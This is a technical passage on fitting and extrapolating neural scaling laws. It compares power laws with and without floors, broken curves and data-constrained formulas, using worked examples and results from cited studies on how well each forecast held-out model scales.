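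One curve is nested in another if fixing a constant in the larger one produces the smaller. The straight line is the squared curve with c = 0, and the pure power law is the power law with a floor of zero. Researchers have also compared nested formulas for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The larger curve always fits the data at least as well, so the forecaster has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

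One common answer is the corrected Akaike information criterion, AICc. When the noise in each measurement is known, it is

AICc = χ² + 2k + 2k(k+1) / (n − k − 1)

where χ² is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its noise variance, k is the number of constants in the curve and n is the number of scales. The lower score wins. The last term guards against fitting noise when there are few data points, and it can be severe. With eight scales, a third constant adds 5.6 points to the score. With five it adds 20, and with four the formula divides by zero.

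In the five-pilot example, allowing for the bend would reduce χ² by only about 3 on average, so AICc would choose the straight line and the forecast would be wrong by 0.17 nats. Five noisy runs are too little data to justify a third constant, so the criterion is working as intended. But this result reflects a lack of evidence, and a forecaster who treats it as proof that the trend is straight will be overconfident.

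The result also depends on which curves are compared. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential decay. The mean squared error of the power law was 50 to 100 times lower for loss against data, and 5 to 100 times lower for loss against model size, with one exception. This is strong evidence against exponential decay, but it isn't evidence for a straight log-log line, because the fitted power laws include a floor and so bend on a plot of raw loss.

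### Predicting scales left out of the fit

The tests so far check for a bend inside the pilot range. A held-out test is closer to the forecaster's problem because it compares candidate curves by their errors on the largest models, which are left out of the fit.

Nezhurina and colleagues used this test to decide whether their curves for CLIP and MaMMUT needed a floor. They fitted two formulas to the lowest ImageNet error reached at each amount of compute, using only the points below a compute cut-off. Both formulas allowed for the bend at very low compute, where models can only guess, but only one had a floor. They then compared each formula's forecasts with the accuracy of larger runs. The second column below gives compute as a multiple of the cut-off.

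| Model type | Compute | Measured accuracy | Forecast with a floor | Forecast without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.6 | 76.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| CLIP | 2.1 | 76.6% | 75.3% | 77.8% |
| CLIP | 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| MaMMUT | 1.0 | 74.9% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| MaMMUT | 2.5 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| MaMMUT | 5.7 | 79.4% | 79.7% | 82.5% |

The formula with a floor had a smaller typical error (root mean square) than the one without: 1.3 percentage points against 1.6 for CLIP, and 0.8 against 2.0 for MaMMUT. The researchers therefore chose it. That choice seems right, but it depended on the more distant runs. The formula without a floor was closer for the two nearer CLIP runs. Its error grew with distance, from 0.8 to 2.2 points for CLIP and from 0.8 to 3.1 for MaMMUT. Testing only up to twice the cut-off would have led them to the wrong formula for CLIP.

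All six forecasts overshot without a floor, while five of the six undershot with one, which suggests that the fitted floor was slightly too high. When Nezhurina and colleagues raised the cut-off to include more data and fitted again, the forecast for the largest CLIP model improved from 77.3% to 77.9% with a floor. The forecast without a floor moved only from 80.6% to 80.5%, because the extra data did little to correct a formula with the wrong shape.

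The 95% confidence intervals were too narrow. None of the six intervals from the formula without a floor contained the measured accuracy, and only two of the six from the formula with a floor did, one of them right at its edge. Such intervals account for uncertainty about the formula's constants, but not for the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

An error of more than about 4% in predicted loss can reasonably count as a failure, judging by published scaling laws. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 language models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. They left out the largest models in each family and predicted their loss. Typical errors were about 4% at best, close to the 3.5% by which loss can vary between repeated runs of one design. By that standard, the five-pilot line fails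 at ten billion parameters, where its error is 9%. However, an error of 4% or less would not show that the trend is straight.

Held-out tests have their own weaknesses. They leave the largest and most informative runs out of the fit, although the forecaster can put them back after choosing a formula. If someone tries many formulas and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error, that error is no longer a fair measure, because the held-out runs helped select the formula. A formula that succeeds at five times the cut-off may still fail further out or under other conditions. The MaMMUT formula that passed here later overshot for a model trained on heavily repeated data.

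### When the best fit gives a worse forecast

The formula that fits best inside the pilot range may not predict best beyond it. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, show this with a vision transformer whose size stayed fixed at 110 million parameters. They pretrained it on images from Google's private JFT-300M collection, gave it ten labelled examples per ImageNet category and measured its error. The errors looked like a straight line when plotted on log-log axes against the number of images the model had processed during pretraining.

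They then fitted a power law with a floor to the results for up to 500 million images. They fixed the exponent at five values from −0.24 to −0.40 (they write the minus sign as part of the exponent) and fitted the floor and the multiplier separately for each. All five curves matched these results almost equally well. The usual procedure is to pick the curve with the smallest error on those points, which would give an exponent of −0.24.

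Next they checked the five curves against the errors measured between one and two billion images. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured values to give small and large errors equal weight. The curve with an exponent of −0.40, at the other end of the range, gave the best forecast.

The usual fit's forecast must have been too optimistic, even though its exponent was too pessimistic. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call larger exponents more favourable, and the usual fit made the excess error seem to shrink more slowly than it did. But as with the assumed floors in the previous section, a steeper curve can match the same observations only if it levels off at a higher floor. Beyond the data, the curve with −0.40 therefore lies above the curve with −0.24. The measured errors were closer to the higher curve, so the usual fit had predicted lower error than the model achieved.

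Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it extrapolates. Their example supports that, and it also weakens any claim that one method scales better than another because its fitted exponent is larger. If exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fit one set of data almost equally well, a smaller difference between two methods' exponents may mean nothing. However, their test extends only two to four times beyond the fitted data, so it can't show that −0.40 would still be the best choice a hundred times beyond the data.

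### Few runs, narrow ranges and changed settings

Published studies often provide too little data for any of these tests. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Among those that reported how many data points they used for each fit, the number ranged from 4 to several hundred, and most fits used fewer than 50. Only 13 papers trained models with more than two billion parameters. Most papers didn't report any meaningful check of the fitted law, and only 28 described how they had fitted the curve. The survey found no agreement on how far beyond its data a law can be trusted.

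Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, derives how small a difference in exponent a data set can reveal. He studies cities and organisms, but the simplest case of his formula also applies to a family of models with independent noise:

smallest detectable difference = 2σ / √V

Here σ is the noise in the logarithm of the loss, and V is the sum of the squared distances of the log scales from their average. With 0.9% noise, five pilot runs spread over one decade of scale are enough to distinguish two exponents that differ by 0.010. Spreading the runs over two decades halves the detectable difference to 0.005. The formula applies to telling two straight lines apart. Detecting a bend takes more data because it requires measuring the slope in different parts of the range.

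If the noise is closer to the 3.5% in the survey by Choshen and colleagues than to OpenAI's 0.02 nats, the squared-term test in the example would need almost 300 pilots in one decade instead of fifteen. A single bad run can also dominate a small fit. Including the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model made forecasts for the largest Pythia model less accurate, even though it was the pilot closest in size to the target. Cross-validation, which leaves out each pilot in turn and predicts it from the rest, failed to identify the 2.8-billion-parameter model as the source of the error. Choshen and colleagues advise training at least five models of different sizes, and they prefer adding a new size to repeating an old one with another seed.

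They also recommend including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, because these make forecasts more accurate. But checkpoints from one run aren't independent measurements, because they share a seed and most of their training. Kirkley found that in 51 years of income figures for 381 American metropolitan areas, treating each year's deviation as independent made the exponent look six times more precise than it was. A forecaster who counts a hundred checkpoints from five runs as a hundred pilots could likewise overstate the precision of a fit, and could mistake one run's peculiarity for a bend.

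Training settings can create or remove a bend. Li and colleagues trained their own models with 12 million to one billion parameters, and found that the best learning rate for the smallest was four times the best rate for the largest. Using the small models' rate throughout makes the large models do worse than they should and flattens the trend, while using the large models' rate makes the small ones do worse and the trend look too steep. In their experiments, the fitted laws changed dramatically with the choice of rate.

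McCourt and colleagues had the opposite problem. More careful tuning slightly improved their large models but made the losses depart from the usual scaling law, so they went back to standard settings. That was reasonable for comparing fault rates, but it is a warning for forecasters. A trend that is straight under the pilots' settings may not be straight under the settings a developer chooses for the final model. The mix of runs can also change along the axis. In their experiment, the smaller models had up to 320 training tokens per parameter and the six largest had at most 20, so comparing thirds on the raw losses would have mixed the effects of size and training length.

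The fitting procedure also adds uncertainty. Li and colleagues found that the fitted constants could change with the algorithm, the error measure and the starting values, and a separate survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), gives the same warning. Li and colleagues also advise against taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, which they found to be very common, because this exaggerates errors at small values. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, however, use logarithms so that relative errors count equally at every scale. The choice matters little for raw language-model loss, because the loss changes by less than half over the pilot range, but it matters a great deal for excess loss. In the example, noise of 0.02 nats is 2.6% of the excess at 100 million parameters and 12% at ten billion, so the logarithmic plot is noisiest at the large scales, where a bend would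 matter most.

### Deciding which runs count before seeing them

Researchers often leave their smallest models out of a fit, which can be reasonable because very small models may still be close to guessing. The start of training is also erratic. When Choshen and colleagues excluded data from the first 10 billion tokens of training, errors for two model families, OPT and Pythia, fell from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

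Excluding the smallest models can also hide a bend. In the running example, the 10-million-parameter pilot provides most of the evidence against a straight line. A forecaster who drops it as an outlier gets a higher R² and a straighter plot, but the forecast at ten billion parameters is still badly wrong. If they try several cut-offs and keep the one that gives the straightest line, the straightness is partly a result of that selection. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing the cut-off in advance or by reporting the forecast for every cut-off they tried.

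Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, set all their criteria before looking at the results. They trained small language models on transcripts of speech recorded around young children and on artificial dialogues written for a two-year-old. They used eight data sizes, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, with three random samples of text at each. A power law with a floor had to pass five checks.

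| Check | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Exponent | Between 0.05 and 1.5, reasonably precise, and the same from different starting values |
| Rival curves | AICc at least 2 points below a log-linear curve, and no more than 2 above one with a squared term |
| Fit and residuals | R² of at least 0.98, no residual beyond 2.5 standard errors, and no more than four in a row with the same sign |
| Leaving out one size at a time | At least seven of the eight sizes predicted to within two standard deviations |
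| Repetition | Consistent results from all three samples of text |

None of the main fits passed. For the smaller model trained on real speech, R² was high, at 0.965, but the simpler log-linear curve had a clearly better AICc than the power law (58.5 against 71.9; lower is better). In typical leave-one-out tests, the power law predicted at most two of the eight sizes to within two standard deviations.

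Feng and Frank don't treat this as evidence against power laws in general, and their training settings are one reason for caution. Every model made 20 passes over its data, whatever the amount. When they tried other settings on five of the data sizes, the original ones were never the best, and in most cases longer training with stronger safeguards against overfitting worked better. Part of the curves' shape may therefore come from settings that suited some data sizes better than others.

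## Curves that can bend, and how well they extrapolate

A forecaster who suspects that a trend isn't straight needs a different curve to extend. Researchers have proposed several, from a power law with one extra constant to curves that can bend any number of times, and tested how well each predicts results at held-out scales. Curves that can bend usually predict better than the straight line, but the most flexible curve isn't always the most accurate, and most tests have covered only short extrapolations.

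### Four formulas, M1 to M4

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues numbered three common formulas M1 to M3 and added their own, M4. Here y is the loss or error, x is scale and α is an exponent:

M1: y = A · x^(−α)

M2: y = E + A · x^(−α)

M3: y = A · (1/x + g)^α

M4: (y − E) / (G − y)^k = A · x^(−α)

M1 is the pure power law, and M2 adds the floor E.

M3 also levels off at large scale. While x is much smaller than 1/g, g hardly matters and the curve is a power law. Once x is much larger than 1/g, the bracket is almost equal to g and y settles at A · g^α. The excess loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/x. When α is small, this is much faster than in M2, so M3 reaches its floor more abruptly.

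The name M3 refers to two different formulas. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the formula that Zhai and colleagues fitted to vision transformers, which has a floor and a separate constant that flattens the curve at small scale. But the M3 results in the paper's main comparison came from Alabdulmohsin's team, whose M3 does not flatten at small scale.

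M4 can flatten at both ends. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues started with a weighted average of G (the loss of a model that guesses at random) and E (the floor). They let the ratio of the two weights fall as a power law, r = A · x^(−α), so y is close to G when x is small and close to E when x is large. Rearranging the average gives (y − E) / (G − y) = r. They then added the constant k, which controls how strongly the guessing level affects the curve. With k = 0, the formula is M2. With k = 1, it is an S-shaped curve on semi-log axes, like the sigmoids that researchers fit to gains from reinforcement learning. For any k, the excess loss approaches a power law at large scale. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set G to the known guessing level and fitted the other four constants.

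The first test of M4 used an artificial problem with a known floor. A simple classifier had to sort points on a 100-dimensional sphere into two classes, and 20% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so no classifier could have an error below 20%. With small training sets, its error was close to that of random guessing. With larger ones the error fell quickly, and only later did the part above 20% shrink as a power law. M2 recovered this power law only when the fit left out all the training sets too small to follow it, while M4 recovered it whatever the cut-off for training-set size. This is useful because a forecaster with real data doesn't know where the power-law region begins.

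### A curve with a break

Caballero and colleagues borrowed a more general curve from astrophysics. It joins several power laws smoothly, so that on log-log axes it looks like a series of nearly straight segments. They call it a broken neural scaling law, and each change of slope is a break. With one break the formula is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The constant a is the limit that y approaches at very large scale, and b sets the height. The first segment has slope −c₀ and the second has slope −(c₀ + c₁), so c₁ is the change in steepness. It is negative if the trend flattens and positive if it steepens. The break is at scale d, and f sets how gradual it is. Each further break adds another bracketed factor to the formula, with its own c, d and f. A curve with one break has six constants, and one with two breaks has nine.

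If a is zero, the local slope is −c₀ − c₁ · s/(1 + s), where s = (x/d)^(1/f). At the break, s is 1, so the slope is halfway between −c₀ and −c₀ − c₁. The middle 80% of the change in slope happens as x grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 2.4 for f = 0.2 and 81 for f = 1.

Suppose that error starts at about 40% and falls with a slope of −0.30, and that a break at x = 100 flattens the slope to −0.10. Then b = 0.40, c₀ = 0.30, c₁ = −0.20, d = 100 and a = 0. At x = 1,000, the straight line gives an error of 0.40 · 1,000^(−0.30) = 0.050. With f = 1, the break multiplies this by (1 + 10)^0.2 = 1.62, which raises the error to about 8.1%.

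| Scale | Line without a break | Sharp break (f = 0.2) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% |

The two broken curves end up in almost the same place but differ near the break. A forecaster with pilot runs up to x = 10 would find it very hard to tell the curve with the sharp break from one with no break.

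Unlike M1 to M4, a broken curve can also change direction. If c₀ + c₁ is negative, error rises after the break, and a second break can bring it down again. Some models behave this way, a pattern called double descent. Caballero and colleagues point out that with enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the formula is right, and they judged it by its forecasts instead.

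### The contests

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues collected about 90 learning curves from image classification, translation, language modelling and a set of language tasks. For most of the curves, they fitted each formula to the lower half of the range of scales and tested it on the upper half, so no forecast went beyond twice the fitted range. They measured error as the typical difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual values, so an error of 0.05 is roughly 5%.

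For translation, the curves were fitted to losses on up to 256 million sentence pairs and used to predict the loss at 512 million. The five models differed in how they combined encoder layers, which process the source sentence, with decoder layers, which generate the translation.

| Translation model | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 0.26 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.010 |
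| 28 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 0.17 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| 6 encoder and 28 decoder layers | 0.23 | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Decoder only | 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.010 |
| Transformer encoder, older type of decoder | 0.19 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.012 |

The decoder-only row repeats three values from the first row, which looks like a copying mistake. The same team later gave Caballero and colleagues somewhat different figures, in which M4's errors range from 0.008 to 0.044 and M1's are about the same as before. M1 was far worse than M4 in both sets of figures.

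These errors have no sign, but M1 was almost certainly too optimistic. M2 adds a positive floor to M1, which raises the predicted loss beyond the data, and M2's forecasts were much closer. M1's errors are also surprisingly large for a single doubling of the data. If the line had matched the last fitted points, an error of 0.17 would mean the slope changed by about 0.25 within that doubling. More likely, the line already missed those points, and a plot would have shown the problem before anyone made a forecast.

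For language-model loss, all the errors were smaller, at around 0.02 for M1 and mostly below 0.002 for M2 and M4. M4 had little advantage over M2 here, probably because the curves were already in the power-law region, where the two formulas are nearly the same.

Caballero and colleagues entered their broken curve in the same contest and counted how often each formula gave the best forecast.

| Formula | Fitted constants | Best on 72 vision tasks | Best on 20 language tasks |
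|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 | 2.8% | 10% |
| M2 | 3 | 4.2% | 5% |
| M3 | 3 | 9.7% | 10% |
| M4 | 4 | 13.9% | 0% |
| Broken curve with one break | 6 | 69.4% | 75% |

M4 won more than 70% of the vision tasks in the original comparison. Its share of wins fell sharply when a stronger method was added, although its forecasts had not changed.

The broken curve's advantage varied a lot. In one test, a large residual network (an older kind of image model) learned ImageNet categories from ten labelled examples of each. M1's error was 0.127, M4's was 0.031 and the broken curve's was 0.007. For a translation model with 28 encoder layers, however, the broken curve's error was 0.017, only slightly lower than M4's 0.018.

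In more than 50 of the 72 vision tasks, M1 and M2 have exactly the same error, which suggests that M2's fitted floor was zero. This can happen when a learning curve falls slowly at first and then steepens, because a positive floor can only make a curve flatter. M4 and the broken curve can fit this shape, which probably explains much of their success.

The broken curve may also have had an advantage in how the researchers fitted it. They describe dropping small-scale points when a sharp early break makes them useless, and choosing the cutoff by testing on the largest-scale points available for fitting. They took the errors for M1 to M4 from Alabdulmohsin's team instead of refitting those curves in the same way. A forecaster could also drop small-scale points before fitting M2.

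The broken curve had less of an advantage when Caballero and colleagues compared it, on the vision-transformer results, with Zhai and colleagues' formula, which already bends at both ends. The broken curve's error was 0.009 against 0.015 in the test with ten examples per category, and 0.0054 against 0.0057 after fuller training on ImageNet. Both differences are within the reported uncertainty.

Caballero and colleagues also show successful forecasts over much longer distances, including one beyond 100,000 times the largest fitted scale. Long extrapolations can therefore work, but a forecaster can't determine their failure rate from a collection of individual plots.

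### A two-constant curve for benchmark accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found no advantage for the broken curve in a later study, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted the accuracy of language models on twelve benchmarks directly from training compute. They trained models with up to 17.6 billion parameters, and for the main comparison they used about 20 training tokens per parameter for every model.

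Their preferred formula has only two constants:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy and C is training compute. For multiple-choice questions, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. What they call a simple power law applies to the negative logarithm of accuracy, while accuracy itself follows an S-shaped curve that can't go below 0% or above 100%. With α = 0.3, for example, accuracies at successive tenfold increases in compute might be 4%, 20%, 45%, 67%, 82% and 90%. The gain per step grows from 16 points to 25 and then shrinks to under 9, even though the negative logarithm of accuracy plotted against compute on logarithmic axes is a straight line.

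The researchers fitted this formula and a broken curve with one break to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for the power law and 2.5 for the broken curve, and each was more accurate on six benchmarks.

That is too close to show which formula is better in general. The broken curve's error was smaller than the power law's by an average of 1.1 points where it won, and larger by 2.1 points where it lost. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the broken curve missed by 0.4 points and the power law by 2.6. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the broken curve missed by 5.6 points and the power law by 1.9.

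The broken curve had fitted the smaller runs more closely, with a typical error of 0.7 points against 1.1, but its forecasts were worse on average, as with the better-fitting exponent of the two (−0.24 and −0.40) in the previous section.

Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the broken curve to all their runs, but the resulting constants are hard to interpret literally. On every benchmark, the fitted break lies beyond the largest run. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fitted limit a is an accuracy of 152%, and the curve passes 100% at about five times the compute of the largest run. The same curve has an f of 3.7, so its slope changes over a roughly ten-million-fold range of compute, far wider than the range of the experiments. The fitted "break" is therefore a long, gentle bend, and its position d doesn't mark any event in training.

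The two-constant formula avoids impossible accuracies because its limits are built in. But 100% may be too high a limit, since some benchmark questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted the ceiling as well, it stayed at 100% for seven benchmarks and came out at a believable 90% to 95% for three. For the other two, it came out at 78% and 51%, which they consider unlikely to be right. Their models were still far from a perfect score on these two, so the data contained little information about the ceiling. Estimating the floor on a loss is difficult for the same reason when the models are well above it.

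They also tried predicting accuracy in two steps, first loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The two-step method's average error in that comparison was 4.4 to 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the power law and 2.0 for the broken curve. They attribute this to errors in the first step carrying over into the second. When they moved the cut-off between fitted and predicted runs, both direct formulas remained fairly stable, and the power law was slightly more reliable.

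The result is weak evidence against broken curves. It better supports choosing a formula that suits the measure, since accuracy has to flatten at both ends and a curve with that property matched a six-constant curve using only two constants. The result also covers only models trained with one recipe and predictions at most 6.7 times beyond the data.

### Adding two power laws

Another way to let a curve bend is to add a second power-law term:

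L = E + A₁ · C^(−α₁) + A₂ · C^(−α₂)

The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the other term comes to make up most of the sum and the slope becomes gentler. This curve can only flatten on log-log axes, whereas a broken curve can also steepen.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses this form to compare optimizers on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It reports that a single power law with a floor overestimates the loss at large scales, which would make extended forecasts too pessimistic. But the constants it publishes for AdamW, the standard optimizer, don't support this claim. The table below shows the losses calculated from those constants, with compute in petaflop-hours (one is 3.6 × 10^18 operations). The largest model used about 220 petaflop-hours.

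| Compute | One power law and a floor | Two power laws and a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.79 | 3.86 |
| 1.7 | 3.12 | 3.11 |
| 13 | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| 220 | 2.49 | 2.52 |
| 22,000 (forecast) | 2.07 | 2.14 |

The two-term curve fits the measured losses almost perfectly within the tested range. Compared with it, the single power law is too low at both ends of that range and slightly too high in the middle. When both are extended to a hundred times the compute of the largest model, the single power law predicts a lower loss, so the study's fits don't show that a power law with a floor is too pessimistic about larger models. The fits also don't test extrapolation, because they measure how well each curve describes all the runs.

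The floor is 1.04 for the single power law and 0.11 for the two-term curve, although the curves stay within 0.07 nats of each other over the tested range. When the researchers capped the single power law's floor at various levels, its exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074. A slow second term can affect the curve in much the same way as a high floor, and it is hard to distinguish the two very well from the available runs.

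The bend also depends on how the researchers counted compute. The fits above include some of the compute used by the embedding layers, which convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. These layers hold a much larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones. When the researchers left them out of the count, the single power law and the two-term curve fitted about equally well. A forecaster who finds a bend should check whether it still appears under another reasonable definition of the horizontal axis.

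### What an extra constant costs

More flexible curves are more sensitive to noise. Suppose a forecaster has three pilot models, with 100 million, 316 million and one billion parameters, whose losses follow the Chinchilla formula from the earlier sections. The true loss at ten billion parameters is 1.85. The table shows the forecasts when all three pilot losses are exact, and when the middle one is off by 0.02 nats, which is about how much the loss varies between repeated runs.

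| Formula | Exact pilots | Middle pilot too high | Middle pilot too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| M2 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| M3 | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.96 |

The noise barely changes M1's forecast, but that forecast is wrong by about 0.16 every time. M2 has the right shape and is exact without noise, yet an error of 0.02 in one pilot moves its forecast by 0.07 to 0.09. Its fitted floor moves much further, from 1.69 to either 1.17 or 1.86. M3 can also bend, and it passes through all three noise-free pilots, but it levels off too early and would never go below 1.90.

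M2 is still the best choice here, since even its noisy forecasts are more accurate than M1's. The comparison would be more favorable to M1 if the true trend were straight or the noise larger, because an unlucky run could then produce a false floor in M2's fit but would only shift M1's line slightly.

A curve with one break has six constants and needs far more data. With eight scales and known noise, its AICc penalty (see the previous section) is about 90 points larger than a straight line's, so it would have to fit much better to be chosen. Some published examples have even less data. Caballero and colleagues fitted results from seven sizes of GPT-3 and predicted an eighth that was more than ten times larger. They say that seven points were enough for the tasks they show because those results varied little between runs, and that many other tasks would need considerably more. Another example,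 with the length of the model's input on the horizontal axis, has only four points, including the held-out data. Four points can't determine six constants, so the forecast must have depended partly on the starting values of the fit.

Noise may also explain the broken curve's worst results in the vision comparison. For MLP-Mixers, another type of image model, it extrapolated worse than a straight line on five of the six tests that used Caltech101, a small set of photographs. In one test, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.13 for the line. The reported uncertainties on Caltech101 were among the largest in the comparison.

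Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the largest few scales from the fitting data and testing each fit on them. This should remove many false bends, but it can only test for breaks that show up in the remaining data.

### Breaks that the data don't reveal

To find out how early a break can be predicted, Caballero and colleagues trained a very small transformer to add four-digit numbers. They varied the training set from 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size they plotted. Performance improved slowly until a sharp break at about 415 examples, then much faster. The broken curve accurately predicted performance on the largest training sets, but only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break.

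They then removed the noise by generating points directly from the fitted formula, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. The fit still needed points up to about 415 examples, where the break occurs. Repeating the pilots more often would therefore have had limited benefit, and the forecaster would still have needed larger training sets.

The earlier worked example shows why. At x = 30, well before the break at 100, the sharp break raises the error by only about one part in 10,000. That is too small for any realistic experiment to measure, and a fitting program can easily miss it even with perfect data. The gradual break raises the error by 5% at the same point and has already reduced the slope from 0.30 to about 0.25. A careful forecaster might detect this, but would find it hard to tell how far the flattening will go.

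Caballero and colleagues conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. They also say that points far below a sharp break are often useless for predicting what happens after it, so small pilot runs can give false confidence even if they cover a wide range of sizes. But the earlier points sometimes help. In some of their successful forecasts, only one fitted point lies beyond the last break, and one point can't determine a slope, so the earlier points must have contributed.

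The limit applies to every formula in this section. In the worked example, a forecast from pilots up to x = 30 would put the error at x = 1,000 at about 5%, whether or not the sharp break exists. If the break exists, the actual error is 8%.

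## Bends caused by limited data or a fixed training budget

Some bends appear without warning, but one common kind results from how the experiment is designed. If researchers make their models larger without adding training text, the gains shrink, even though larger models trained on more text would keep improving.

### A data set can act like a floor

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their language models has three parts:

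L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, A/N^α is the loss due to limited model size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited training text. The earlier examples assumed unlimited text, so the last term was zero. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated B at 410.7 and β at 0.28.

Increasing N shrinks only the middle term, so if D stays fixed, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β instead of E. Suppose a forecaster trains pilot models with 100 million and one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and draws a straight line through their losses on log-log axes. The table compares the line with the formula, first for larger models trained on the same 20 billion tokens and then for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

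| Parameters | Loss with 20 billion tokens | Loss from the line | Loss with 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 10^9 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 10^10 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.13 |
| 10^11 | 2.30 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

With the text fixed, the line overshoots by 0.17 nats at ten billion parameters and by 0.39 at 100 billion. No model of any size could get below 2.23 on 20 billion tokens, and the line has already passed that level at ten billion parameters. If the text grows with the model, the ten-billion-parameter model does better than the line predicts. (The match at 100 billion is a coincidence.)

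Subtracting the true floor of 1.69 doesn't straighten the fixed-text curve. The slope of its excess loss falls from 0.17 between the pilots to 0.11 and then 0.06 over the next two tenfold steps. When the text grows with the model, the slope stays at about 0.30.

This bend is hard to recognise from the losses alone. With D fixed, the formula is a power law with a floor, the curve called M2 in the previous section. Fitting M2 to the fixed-text runs gives an excellent fit and a floor of 2.23 nats, of which 0.54 come from the size of the data set. A forecaster could easily mistake the whole floor for the lowest loss that language models can reach.

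Developers of large language models were in a similar position until 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3, Jurassic and Gopher, which have 175 to 280 billion parameters and were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. In the formula, limited size accounts for 0.05 nats of the loss of Gopher, the largest of the three, and limited text accounts for 0.25. Doubling Gopher's size would have lowered its loss by about 0.01 nats, and doubling its training text would have lowered it by about 0.04.

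### Repeated data

The formula assumes that every token is new. It can't distinguish a developer who stops training early, and could simply continue, from one who has run out of text and can only repeat it. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the two cases. In their formula, D counts only distinct examples, and T counts all the examples the model processes, including repeats:

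L = E + (L₀ − E) · h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses at random, like G in M4. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀. The first two terms of h represent too small a model and too little training, and the third represents overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. The formula behaves like the one from Hoffmann and colleagues when h is small, the data are plentiful and each example appears once.

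The overfitting term grows with N, so the curve can turn upward. With unlimited training, b/T^β vanishes, and setting the derivative of the remaining terms to zero gives the best model size:

N* = (α · a · D^δ / (γ · c))^(1/(α+γ))

Beyond N*, a larger model does worse however long it trains. With the exponents Bryant and Liu use as an illustration (α = 0.34, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1), ten times as much distinct data raises the best model size about 15-fold. They saw the upturn in experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With 60,000 distinct images, the best network had about 250,000 parameters.

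Bryant and Liu ran four sets of small experiments, varying model size, distinct data and training length, and also refitted five published collections of language-model runs. They recorded the lowest loss on new examples reached during training. In one test, they fitted each formula without the tenth of the runs that used the most compute, then predicted those runs. The table gives some of the typical errors in log loss. The middle column is for a formula from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which each further repetition of the data counts for less.

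| Data | Hoffmann and colleagues | Muennighoff and colleagues | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.127 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 0.156 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Simulated fluid flow | 0.322 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| Short children's stories | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.183 |
| Published language models, repeated text | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.060 |

Across nine data sets and two kinds of held-out test, the new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 cases. One exception was the children's stories, where the 2023 formula's error was less than half the new formula's. The biggest improvement was on the digits, where some training sets had as few as ten images, far outside the conditions for which Hoffmann and colleagues designed their formula.

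The last row matters most for language models, and it shows a moderate improvement. The four new sets of experiments used about 6 × 10^18 operations in total, a twentieth of what it takes to train a single one-billion-parameter pilot model on 20 billion tokens. They are good evidence that the curve can turn upward, but they can't show where the upturn begins for a large language model.

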